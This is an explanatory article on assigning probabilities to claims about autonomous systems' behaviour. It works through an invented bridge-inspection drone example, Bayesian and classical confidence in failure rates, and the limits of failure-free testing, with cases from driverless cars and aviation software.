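# Assigning Probabilities to Claims About an Autonomous System's Behaviour Across Its Operating Conditions

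## Autonomous systems, operating conditions and the limits of testing

An autonomous system is a machine or program that pursues a goal without a person steering it from moment to moment. Driverless cars, survey drones and software agents are examples. Anyone deciding whether to use one wants to know how it will behave. Nobody can watch it in every situation it will meet, so they have to estimate the probability that a stated claim about the system is true, given the evidence so far. The claim might be that a delivery robot fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 trips. The evidence comes from test runs, simulations and records of real use. Software engineers have worked on this statistical problem since at least the 1980s, when they were already matching their tests to patterns of real use.

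The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines autonomy as the ability to achieve goals while operating independently of external control. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 guide from Britain's defence science laboratory, distinguishes autonomy from automation. An automated machine does what its programmers foresaw, while an autonomous one can respond to situations that nobody anticipated. Buyers want this ability, but it also makes the system's behaviour hard to vouch for. When a drone is remotely piloted, the pilot notices fog and slows down. Without a pilot, the drone has to detect the fog and slow down itself, and somebody has to test both functions.

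A system's operational envelope is the set of conditions in which its makers intend it to work. Engineers of road vehicles call it the operational design domain. The standard definition, which BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces, covers weather, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023) sets rules for listing such conditions in a hierarchy. According to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, developers must show that the vehicle drives safely inside the domain, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If they cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough inside the domain, they may have to narrow it.

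A single mission rarely uses the whole envelope. The part it does use is called the mission envelope, and the Department of Defense warns that if this isn't clearly defined, developers and users end up expecting different things of the same machine. Either envelope can be divided into operating conditions, or cells, such as "strong wind, fog, daylight". The operational profile gives the share of real use that falls in each cell. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) describe the envelope as an operational profile without the frequencies. Two operators can fly the same drone within the same envelope and have quite different profiles, because one works on a foggy coast and the other in a desert.

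Here, a test is one run in known conditions that ends in a pass or a failure. The assessor chooses what counts as a failure, which may be a death, a crash, a near miss or a human takeover. The assessor has to choose before counting failures, because a car that has never crashed may still have needed dozens of takeovers.

### Why nobody can test everything

The obvious way to learn how a system behaves across its operating conditions is to test it in all of them. The Department of Defense divides the question of how much testing is enough into test quality, which is whether each test is realistic, and test quantity, which is whether there are enough different tests to characterise the system. Repeating the same test does not make the quantity sufficient. A hundred flights on the same calm morning show how much the results vary on calm mornings, but not how the system behaves in fog.

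The repeated flights lack what the department calls coverage, the range of input conditions under which people understand the system. (Code coverage, the share of a program's instructions that a test has run, is a different measure and may indicate little about the whole machine.) The guidebook lists the conditions that would need covering. Weather includes temperature, pressure, humidity, cloud, precipitation, light, wind, currents, sun angle and visibility. Terrain adds vegetation, buildings, slopes, obstacles, surface hardness, snow and ice. Background clutter ranges from pedestrians and wildlife to radio traffic. Adversaries may do any number of things, and there may be no friendly teammates or many, each with its own role. All of these can occur together, at different distances and with different timing, which the department says easily produces "billions to trillions of combinations".

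Thirty factors with only two settings each make 2³⁰ combinations, a little over a billion, and forty make more than a trillion. One drone flying twenty-minute sorties back to back would need about 38,000 years to try a billion combinations once each. Real factors such as wind speed are also continuous, so the number of combinations depends on how finely testers divide them. In *The Test and Evaluation of Intelligent Autonomous Systems (IAS)*, a 2019 paper from the defence company QinetiQ, Figueiredo, Cook and Biggs noted that even a simple camera-based system for avoiding obstacles soon generates an almost infinite set of cases to review. The Institute for Defense Analyses in the United States likewise concludes that normal testing cannot reach every decision an autonomous system could face. Simulation can cover more combinations, and the Department of Defense speaks of running trillions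 of scenarios faster than real time, but passing a simulated test is evidence of real behaviour only to the extent that the simulator resembles the world.

Engineers cannot test an ordinary machine under every condition, so they test the hardest cases and assume it will handle the easier ones, as a bridge that holds forty tonnes will also hold ten. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, argues that this reasoning fails for AI because experiments show that success in a hard scenario does not reliably carry over to an easier one. A vehicle that gets through a complex intersection may still fail at a simpler one. He also points out that a failed test can refute the claim that a system always behaves well, but no finite number of passes can prove it. Conventional software has accepted measures of how much of the program the tests have exercised. In his view, neural networks have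 no equivalent, because exercising a network's internal units is not the same as covering the situations that matter for safety.

Zhao and colleagues observe that a tester could achieve perfect coverage and still not know the probability of a crash on a randomly chosen trip. They recall an old study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation, on average. A team could remove many of these faults and barely change how often the software failed. Decision-makers need to infer how the system will behave in the conditions they care about from the tests they can run, with the uncertainty stated. The Department of Defense recommends a similar approach, in which testers frame testable hypotheses about the system's behaviour, design experiments around them, and use Bayesian statistics to combine the results with prior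 knowledge.

### A drone with twelve operating conditions

In an invented example, a company has built a drone that inspects bridges on its own. Its operational envelope covers light, moderate and strong wind, day and dusk, and clear air and fog, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 operating conditions. A flight fails if the drone hits something or a safety pilot has to take over. The company flew 50 test flights in each of eleven conditions and saw no failures. In the twelfth, strong wind with fog at dusk, it managed only 20 flights, and 3 of them failed.

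| Failures / flights | Day, clear | Day, fog | Dusk, clear | Dusk, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light wind | 0 / 50 | 0 / 50 | 0 / 50 | 0 / 50 |
| Moderate wind | 0 / 50 | 0 / 50 | 0 / 50 | 0 / 50 |
| Strong wind | 0 / 50 | 0 / 50 | 0 / 50 | 3 / 20 |

The drone failed on 3 of 570 flights, or about 0.5%, but all three failures occurred in the 20 flights that combined strong wind, fog and dusk, a failure rate of 15%. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because if the conditions made no difference, the chance of all three failures falling among those 20 flights would be about 1 in 27,000. The drone flew without failure when only two of the conditions were present: 50 times in strong wind and fog by day, 50 times in strong wind on clear evenings, and 100 times in fog at dusk with lighter wind. Engineers who started from a calm, clear day and varied one factor at a time would have tested five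 conditions and seen no failures, because they would never have combined all three factors.

Inspecting a bridge on clear summer days has a mission envelope of three cells, all with clean records, while year-round work on an estuary may need all twelve. The table also doesn't show how often an operator will meet each condition. The test programme flew 3.5% of its flights in strong wind with fog at dusk because the weather and the budget allowed that many, but the share in real use could be far smaller or several times larger.

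Each cell covers many different situations. "Strong wind" includes both steady wind and gusts, and the twelve conditions leave out rain, cold and low sun. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) proposes dividing the cells until the failure rate is likely to be the same for all samples within each one. He admits that this is hardly possible to do systematically with realistic resources, and settles for dividing as finely as one can, arguing that a rough model of the conditions is better than none.

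### Flights as independent trials

To get from a table of passes and failures to a probability, one needs a model of how failures arise. The usual starting point treats each flight in a given condition as a trial that fails with the same probability θ, whatever happened on the flights before it. Statisticians call this a Bernoulli process, and tossing a lopsided coin is the standard picture. Under it the probability of seeing exactly *k* failures in *n* flights is

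$$\Pr(k \mid n, \theta) = \binom{n}{k}\,\theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}$$

where the first factor counts the orders in which the failures could have occurred. For 3 failures in 20 flights there are 1,140 such orders. If θ is 0.15, the formula gives a 24% chance of this exact result. But it gives 6% if θ is 0.05 and 7% if θ is 0.30, so failure rates that differ by a factor of six could each have produced the drone's record without any great coincidence. Twenty flights do not pin much down.

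In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply the model to autonomous cars, counting each mile as one trial. The model assumes a finished version of the vehicle and an environment that stays the same, but manufacturers update their cars while road tests are still running. Zhao and colleagues defend the model as an acceptable approximation in many practical cases, and warn that it may not hold.

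Independence is the assumption more likely to fail, and whether it holds depends heavily on what counts as a trial. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that repeatedly decides whether to let a car's planned move go ahead. They require every decision in the count to come from a stable operational profile and a fixed slice of conditions, such as daytime driving on dry urban roads at 10 to 15 metres per second with one version of the software. Even then, they call independence "only approximate, at best". For example, their made-up sample log has six successive decisions, two of them errors, while the distance to an object ahead shrinks from 24.6 to 20.9 metres, which takes about half a second at the listed closing speeds. The six decisions appear to belong to a single encounter,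 so treating them as separate trials would count that encounter six times. Whole flights are a safer unit for the drone, but they may not be independent either. If the company flew all 20 of its difficult flights on one evening, with one patch of fog and one damp sensor, it has learned less than it would have from 20 independent flights.

### Chance in the world and uncertainty about a rate

Two different things go by the name of probability here. The failure probability θ belongs to the drone and its surroundings. It is the fraction of flights that would fail if the company could go on flying in that condition for ever, with the drone unchanged. Software often does the same thing every time it gets the same input, which can make it seem odd to speak of chance at all. The definition in Zhao and colleagues deals with this. Let *x* stand for one fully specified situation, let *I*(*x*) be 1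 if the system fails in it and 0 if it does not, and let *Op*(*x*) be the operational profile, which describes how often the situation comes up. Then

$$\theta = \int I(x)\,Op(x)\,dx$$

Every particular situation either defeats the drone or does not. The chance lies in which situation comes along next.

The other probability describes what people know. Nobody knows θ, but it has a fixed value, so a claim such as "θ is below 0.10" is either true or false. A probability of 60% for that claim expresses how strongly the evidence supports it. More flights will change this probability without changing θ.

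Bayes' rule shows how to revise the second kind of probability when data arrive. Suppose that, from experience with earlier designs, the company's engineers think only two values of θ are plausible in strong wind with fog at dusk: 0.05, which they would call sound, and 0.20, which they would call poor. Four in five earlier designs turned out sound, so take 1,000 designs, 800 sound and 200 poor, each flown 20 times. A sound design has a 6.0% chance of failing exactly three times, and a poor one has a 20.5% chance. About 48 sound designs and 41 poor ones would therefore match the company's record of three failures in 20 flights. Since 48 of these 89 designs are sound, the probability that this drone is sound drops from 80% to 54%.

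The 80% is the prior and the 54% is the posterior. In symbols, for a claim *H* and data *D*,

$$\Pr(H \mid D) = \frac{\Pr(D \mid H)\,\Pr(H)}{\Pr(D)}$$

where Pr(*D*) is the overall probability of the data, summed over every possibility (the 89 in 1,000). The prior matters a lot with so few flights. Engineers who had begun at even odds would have come out at 22%.

In practice θ could be anything between 0 and 1. Zhao and colleagues accordingly spread the prior over the whole range and, after *k* failures in *n* trials, compute the probability that θ is no greater than some bound *p*:

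$$\Pr(\theta \le p \mid k, n) = \frac{\int_0^{p} \theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,dF(\theta)}{\int_0^{1} \theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,dF(\theta)}$$

*F* is the prior. For every possible failure rate, the denominator multiplies the prior probability of that rate by the probability of the data given that rate, then adds up the results. The numerator does the same for only the rates that satisfy the claim. This is the same calculation that gave 48 out of 89, but with a continuum of designs instead of two kinds.

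A forecast involves both chance and uncertainty about the failure rate, and confusing the two gives wrong answers. The engineers who began at 80% now assign a probability of 0.54 to the drone failing on 5% of flights in strong wind with fog at dusk, and 0.46 to it failing on 20%. They should therefore expect the next such flight to fail with probability 0.54 × 0.05 + 0.46 × 0.20, or about 12%. The probability of ten such flights in a row without a failure is 37%, because the same failure rate, whether 5% or 20%, applies to all ten. Treating 12% as the drone's known failure rate would give 28%, which is too low.

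## What a claim about behaviour can assert

The drone's makers could promise a customer that it rarely fails in fog, that it rarely fails on a typical job, or that it rarely fails in each of its twelve conditions. The same 570 flights support these promises to very different degrees.

Suppose the customer will accept failures on at most 5% of flights, and let θ_c be the failure probability in condition *c*. A claim about one condition is that θ_c is at most 0.05 for one named condition, say moderate wind on a clear day. A claim about the mission average is that

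$$\sum_c w_c\,\theta_c \le 0.05$$

where *w_c* is the share of the mission's flights that take place in condition *c*. A claim about every condition is that even the largest θ_c is at most 0.05. The average can meet the limit while one condition breaks it badly, because the easy flights make up for the hard ones.

A system's average failure rate depends on the conditions it operates in as well as on the system itself. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) treats winter and summer driving in one city as two distributions over traffic scenarios, and gives the same car a separate failure probability for each season. The drone's overall rate of 3 failures in 570 flights, or 0.53%, applies only to the mix of weather the company flew in. At the rates observed in each condition, an operator who flew equally often in all twelve conditions would see failures on 1.25% of flights.

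### The drone with a uniform prior

Assigning a probability to any of these claims requires a prior. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible before the first flight. Robotics researchers often use it to report trials, as in *Memory Without Curation* (2026), a paper on giving robots a memory. After *k* failures in *n* flights, the posterior is Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k* + 1), and the area under its curve to the left of 0.05 is the probability that the failure rate in that condition meets the customer's limit.

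With no failures the area has a simple formula:

$$\Pr(\theta \le p \mid 0, n) = 1-(1-p)^{n+1}$$

For a condition with 50 clean flights this gives 1 − 0.95⁵¹ = 1 − 0.073, or about 93%.

In strong wind with fog at dusk, 3 failures in 20 flights give a Beta(4, 18) distribution for the failure probability. The area below 0.05 equals the chance of at least four failures in 21 independent trials that each fail with probability 0.05. The chances of zero, one, two and three failures are 34.1%, 37.6%, 19.8% and 6.6%, which add up to 98.1%. The claim that the failure probability is below 0.05 therefore has a probability of about 2%.

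For a condition the drone has never flown in, such as rain, the probability is 5%. A uniform prior puts 5% of its weight below 0.05, and there are no flights in that condition to update it. The hard condition has a lower probability than the unknown one because the drone failed three times in it.

Pooling all 570 flights as if they came from a single condition gives Beta(4, 568), and the probability that the pooled rate is at least 5% falls to about one in a billion. *Memory Without Curation* pools its robot tasks this way, but each task had the same number of trials, so the pooled rate equals the plain average across tasks. The drone's hard condition had fewer flights than the others, so pooling gives it less weight than a plain average would.

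A bound in every condition is much harder to support. If the conditions are independent, in the sense that learning about one reveals nothing about the others, the probabilities multiply. For the eleven clean conditions,

$$0.927^{11} \approx 0.43$$

The system has a 93% chance of meeting the limit in each of the eleven clean conditions, but only a 43% chance of meeting it in all eleven. Including the hard condition multiplies this by 0.019, which leaves less than 1%. For a customer who needs the system to meet the limit in the eleven clean conditions and in rain, the chance is 43% × 5%, or about 2%.

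The answer also depends on where the engineers draw the lines between conditions. If they split each of the eleven in two, with 25 clean flights in each half, every half has a 74% chance of meeting the limit and the chance that all 22 do is about 0.1%, even though the drone and its flights are the same. Following Wiesbrock's advice to divide conditions as finely as possible therefore lowers the probability that every condition meets the limit, unless the analysis also uses evidence from each condition to assess its neighbours.

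### Dependence between conditions

A drone carries the same cameras and software in every operating condition, so it is a poor assumption that its performance in one condition is independent of its performance in another. If its obstacle detection is good in light wind, it is probably good in moderate wind too.

If the drone has a 93% chance of meeting the limit in each condition, the chance that it meets the limit in all eleven could be anywhere from 20% to 93%. It is 93% if the conditions all pass or all fail together. It is 20% if at most one condition can fail, because the eleven 7.3% chances of failure then add up to 80%. Shared hardware usually pushes the figure above the 43% that would hold if the conditions were independent. Trade-offs can push it below 43%, for example if engineers chose a setting that makes the drone better in fog but worse in low sun.

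Dependence also changes the 93%, because a clean flight in one condition is then evidence about the others. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a paper on systems built from several language-model agents, uses a model with this kind of dependence. Each type of task has its own success rate. The rates scatter around a shared mean μ, and a second shared number ν controls how tightly they cluster. Results on one type of task shift the estimates of μ and ν, which in turn shift the estimates for every other type. The paper reports the range of answers across 32 different priors for μ and ν.

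Suppose the engineers concluded from the drone's clean records that failure rates in the eleven conditions scatter around 5% (μ = 0.95 for success, with ν = 20), rather than around 50% as under the uniform prior. After fifty clean flights in each condition, each would be 97% likely to meet the limit, and all eleven together 72% likely. In the extreme case where the eleven share exactly one failure rate, all 550 clean flights are evidence about that rate, and the probability that it exceeds the limit falls below one in a trillion.

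The 43% also depends on a pessimistic assumption. Eleven independent uniform priors imply that, before the first flight, the chance of all eleven conditions meeting the limit was about 1 in 200 trillion. Few engineers would build a drone if they thought it that unlikely to meet the limit. Assuming one shared failure rate is suspect too, because the engineers would be grouping these eleven conditions on the basis of their clean results, and the twelfth shows that the drone's failure rate can change sharply when familiar conditions combine. A figure for "every condition" means little unless the assessor also states how the conditions are assumed to be related.

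### Lasting without a failure, and freedom from faults

A bound on a failure rate is a different claim from a forecast that nothing will go wrong. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, separate confidence in a bound from the probability that software will handle its next *m* demands without failing. With a uniform prior on a drone's failure rate and 50 flights without a failure, the chance that the next *m* flights are also failure-free is 51/(51 + *m*). For another 50 flights, that is only about 50%, even though the drone is 93% likely to meet the 5% limit on its failure rate, because a drone that meets the limit can still fail occasionally.

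A system that operates for long enough will fail unless its failure rate is exactly zero. A zero rate is therefore of interest in aviation, where the requirement is that no catastrophic failure should be expected in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) start from this requirement in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*. They distinguish a fault, a defect in the software, from a failure, which happens when the software runs and goes wrong. Reviewers look for faults by reading requirements and code, which gives them confidence that the software has none that could cause a failure of the severity in question.

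If that confidence is *p*ₙf, and faulty software would fail on each flight with probability *q*, the chance of surviving *n* flights is

$$p_{nf} + (1-p_{nf})(1-q)^n$$

Suppose the drone's navigation code is 90% likely to be free of dangerous faults, and would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each flight if it had one. The chance of failure on the next flight is 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. The chance of 10,000 flights without a failure is just over 90%. A drone known to have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each flight has the same risk on its next flight, but only a 37% chance of completing 10,000 flights without a failure.

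The claim that a system has no faults suits simple software. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses the example of a nuclear reactor's protection system, which is simple enough that an assessor might be 70% confident it has no faults. For the machine-learned parts of a driverless car, Salako and Muhammad instead assume that the failure probability has a small positive lower bound. They cite an evaluation of 16 leading pedestrian detectors, all of which made errors.

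An engineer may claim that one particular fault is gone, even from a learned system. In late 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, recalled 3,067 vehicles because some would stop for a school bus and then drive on while its lights were still flashing. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the behaviour appeared with a software release that August. The new software sometimes determined that a car was blocking the bus and should move. Waymo finished installing a fix in mid-November. Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) that the regulator was investigating whether the fix had worked, since most of the known incidents came after it. The fix may have been inadequate, or the cars may have been passing buses for other reasons. Removing a known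 fault does not support the claim that the cars stay stopped for school buses if another fault has the same effect.

### Being safer than a person

Comparing an autonomous system with human drivers involves two uncertain failure rates. Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. It reports 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death, which is about 3 crashes compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark.

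The human rate is harder to establish than the machine's. Waymo must report any contact that causes or allegedly causes damage or injury, while people leave about a third of injury crashes unreported to the police. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to account for the unreported crashes. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall to about 2.6 and the reduction would fall from 82% to about 74%, so the human rate would still be well above Waymo's. Waymo also adjusts the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) doesn't need mileage because it compares only the mix of crash types among crashes that occurred, so it can show what kinds of crash driverless cars have but not whether they crash less often.

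A lower overall rate is also an average across different kinds of crash. Waymo's rate of injury crashes between vehicles was 96% below the benchmark at intersections, but only 48% below it for front-to-rear crashes. A car can also have a lower crash rate than human drivers and still break an important rule. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the US accident investigation agency NTSB, describes a January morning in Austin when one automated car and five vehicles with human drivers passed a stopped school bus. Parents may reasonably expect an automated car to stop for a school bus even when human drivers don't.

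### Meeting a specification over a whole run

Some requirements concern the course of a run as well as its outcome. Engineers write them in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A flight satisfies "always at least 5 metres from the bridge" only if the drone keeps that distance at every moment. If the drone had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of coming too close in each second, it would satisfy the rule on 89% of twenty-minute flights.

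Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, analyse a car approaching a stretch of pavement that may hold a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. The car must stop at a set point if and only if there is a pedestrian, and must not stop earlier. They compute the probability that a whole run meets these rules from the rates at which the car's vision system confuses the three cases. The result holds for a given starting state and a given object on the pavement, so a probability for real streets also requires knowing how often pedestrians are there. They also find that tuning the vision system to miss as few pedestrians as possible, as designers usually do, is not always the best way to meet the rules, because a needless stop breaks them too.

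Without a model of the system, one can estimate the probability from the share of independent runs that satisfy the formula. *SENTIL* (2026), a tool for checking systems while they run, does this. A run that violates the formula counts as a failure, and the statistics are the same as for the drone's flights. Temporal logic can also provide a margin, called robustness. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) illustrates it with a robot that must stay within range of a wifi router, where the margin depends on the point of the robot's path farthest from the router. Under the 5-metre rule, a pass-or-fail record treats a flight that came no closer than 9 metres the same as one that came within 5.1 metres, but the first has a margin of 4 metres and the second has a margin of 10 centimetres.

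### What to settle before counting

The assessor has to choose a unit of exposure, such as a flight or a job, because the failure rate depends on it. If each job takes two flights and flights fail independently, a 5% failure rate per flight is 9.75% per job. For a safety monitor, Salako and Muhammad count each decision as one unit, rather than each camera frame or sensor reading used to make it. Rushby and colleagues count whole flights.

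Definitions of failure vary, even between similar robot experiments. In *OpenRUA* (2026), a run succeeds if the robot reaches the goal at any moment, even if it then undoes its work. *WISE* (2026) counts partial completion as failure and allows no retries or human help. In the school-bus case, Waymo's recall report lists no collisions and 12 traffic citations, while Austin's schools documented 19 violations. The counts may cover somewhat different incidents, but an assessor who defined failure as a collision would have recorded no failures.

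A claim about collisions should also specify their severity. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Counting all collisions equally would obscure the serious ones, but including only those would leave very few events to learn from, so an assessor may need a separate claim for each level of harm.

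Someone also has to decide what happened on each run. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues point out in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that the usual calculations assume these decisions are always correct. In practice, some are wrong. For *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a second group rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 robot trials and disagreed with the first verdict on success in 2.31% of those. If the drone's reviewers had wrongly passed that share of its 567 clean flights, they would have missed about 13 failures, over four times the number they recorded.

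The judge must also know what the claim counts as part of the system. In the Austin incident, the driverless car stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. One could argue that the software alone behaved sensibly and got bad advice, but the taxi service, which includes the remote worker, failed.

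### When a safety monitor steps in

A safety monitor makes judging even harder. When it overrides the main software and stops the vehicle, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, and a safe stop doesn't show that stopping was necessary.

Salako and Muhammad propose fixing in advance the rule that the monitor should intervene if and only if carrying on would break a stated safety condition. If the monitor lets the plan go ahead and nothing else interferes, later sensor records show whether it was right. If it intervenes, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. The two errors in their sample log are a stop that reconstruction showed was unnecessary and a plan that the monitor allowed but later records showed was dangerous. Analysts can do the reconstruction with a simulator, or with recorded road data and a model of how other drivers would have reacted. Salako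 and Muhammad accept that the result depends on the model and may not be definitive, but they treat the resulting labels as correct in their statistics.

Whether a false alarm counts as a failure depends on the claim. A needless stop in a safe place is a success if the claim is that the vehicle doesn't hit anything, but a failure if the claim is that it completes its trips. A monitor that never lets the vehicle move would satisfy the first claim every time. For a claim about the monitor itself, false alarms and missed dangers are both errors, but very different ones, and a log that doesn't distinguish them can lead to wrong inferences later. Evaluating a claim about the main software without its monitor depends on reconstructing what would have happened wherever the monitor intervened.

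The drone has the same problem, because its definition of failure includes takeovers by a safety pilot. Suppose all three failures in strong wind with fog at dusk were takeovers, and the customer cares only about flights that would have ended in a collision. If reviewers find that all three takeovers were needed to prevent a collision, the probability that the drone meets the 5% limit stays at 2%. It rises to 8% if two were needed, to 28% if one was, and to 66% if none were.

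## Confidence from failure-free testing, and how much testing it takes

Eleven of the drone's twelve operating conditions have 50 flights each and no failures. With a uniform prior, that record makes it about 93% likely that the drone meets the customer's 5% limit in any one of them. An engineer who distrusts priors can get almost the same number without one. A drone that fails on exactly 5% of flights has a 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%, chance of completing 50 flights without a failure, and a worse drone has a smaller chance. The engineer therefore claims with 92.3% confidence that the drone meets the 5% limit in that condition.

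*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) explains that 95% classical confidence in a bound means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. Bayesian confidence describes the particular system rather than the test. It is the probability that the system meets the bound, given its record and a prior. With no failures and a uniform prior, the two calculations differ by a single trial (0.95⁵⁰ against 0.95⁵¹), so they are easy to confuse.

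With other priors, classical confidence and the Bayesian probability can differ widely. Suppose that only 100 of every 1,000 drone designs are good, failing on 1% of flights, and the other 900 fail on 6%. A good design has a 60.5% chance of completing 50 flights without failure and a bad one has a 4.5% chance, so about 61 good designs and 41 bad ones would do so. The probability that this drone meets the limit is then 60%. If 900 of the 1,000 designs were good, it would be 99%. Classical confidence is 92.3% in both cases, because it does not depend on how common good designs are. A regulator who puts hundreds of designs through the same test may care most about the share of bad designs that pass, which classical confidence limits to 7.7%. Someone about to fly this drone over a busy road needs the Bayesian probability that it meets the limit.

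### How many clean trials a claim needs

To claim a bound *p* with classical confidence *c*, the tester needs enough trials that a system failing at rate *p* would rarely survive them all:

$$(1-p)^n \le 1-c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, 95% confidence requires about 3/*p* clean trials, and 99% requires about 4.6/*p*. For the drone's 5% limit, 95% confidence requires exactly 59 clean flights, so the company is nine flights short in each of its clean conditions. If one flight fails, it needs 93 flights in all, and if two fail, it needs 124.

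Failure-free testing can support some demanding claims. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the example of a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system. The system acts only when something else has gone wrong, so engineers measure its failures per demand. Claiming a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 demands with 99% confidence takes 4,603 demands without a failure. If each demand took ten minutes, a test rig running day and night would finish in 32 days. The simulated demands would have to match the real ones in kind and frequency.

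Deaths on the road are far rarer, at 1.09 per 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2013. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used that rate in a widely cited study of driverless cars. Zhao and colleagues report that, under RAND's method, the cars must drive 275 million miles without a fatality before one can claim with 95% confidence that they are as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving round the clock at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

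Even a good car could easily fail this test. A car with the same fatality rate as the average human driver would have a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. A car twice as safe would have a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. Zhao and colleagues also point out that redesigning the car after a fatal crash could make the data collected so far obsolete.

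For civil airliners, the most often quoted requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing that at 95% confidence takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years on one test rig. Littlewood and Strigini note that even this requirement allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a 30-year lifetime. Their figure implies roughly 100 million flying hours, so the fleet's entire working life would supply only about a thirtieth of the hours the test needs.

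### Why testing alone cannot show extreme reliability

In the early 1990s, the NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that experiments could not establish such low failure rates for software. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion from a Bayesian calculation. With a uniform prior, the drone's 50 clean flights in one condition gave it only about an even chance of 50 more. Longer records have the same limit. After a thousand clean flights, the chance of a thousand more is still about one half, because a drone that fails once in a thousand flights could quite easily have produced the same record. Littlewood and Strigini's version, which measures time instead of trials and uses a slightly different prior, gives exactly one half. An assessor who starts from ignorance would therefore need to observe a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of a billion more.

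One reply is that nobody starts from ignorance, since an aircraft maker knows its engineers, its methods and its earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini accept this but doubt that such knowledge is strong enough. In the simplest version of their formula, an assessor who initially gives the system an even chance of running *b* hours without failure will, after *t* failure-free hours of testing, give it an even chance of running a further *b* + *t* hours without failure. For that figure to be a million hours after a thousand hours of testing, the assessor must have started at 999,000, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior.

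A good track record doesn't justify such a strong prior. If a development method has produced ten ultra-reliable products in ten attempts, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the eleventh attempt has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short, which is far too high for an airliner. Littlewood and Strigini think that combining the track record with a long failure-free test helps, but not dramatically. Prior beliefs make more difference when the claim is less extreme. In Zhao and colleagues' analysis, an assessor who already has strong confidence in the car's design needs only 69 million fatality-free miles instead of 275 million.

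The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same, but developers fix the faults they find. Littlewood and Strigini answer that fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. After 40 failures in one command-and-control program, the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures at that point. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way they see to rule that out is another long run without failures. For driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues defend assuming a constant failure rate partly on the grounds that a simple safety system, separate from the learned software, may keep the car's overall reliability stable while that software changes.

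Engineers can also build in redundancy. Suppose an aircraft has two separately written programs, each of which fails in about 1 of every 32,000 hours, and a catastrophe happens only if both fail in the same hour. If their failures were independent, that would happen about once in a billion hours, and each program would need only about 95,000 failure-free hours of testing. Butler and Finelli objected that independence is itself an unproven claim, and that measuring how often both programs fail together takes as long as testing the whole system. Experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite found much less benefit from separate programs than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are hard for every team of programmers. If the second program failed in just 1% of the hours in which the first did, both would fail together over 300 times as often as they would if their failures were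 independent.

A mathematical proof can cover every input at once, which testing cannot. However, a proof applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Proof tools have improved greatly since 1993 but have not removed this problem, which is severe for a machine that has to recognise pedestrians.

Some systems are extremely reliable, and data from large fleets can demonstrate this after deployment. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo (2026) reported in June, a fleet would cover 275 million miles in about sixteen months. That evidence can justify continuing or expanding the service, but it comes too late for the decision to start, and the public bears the risk while the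 miles accumulate.

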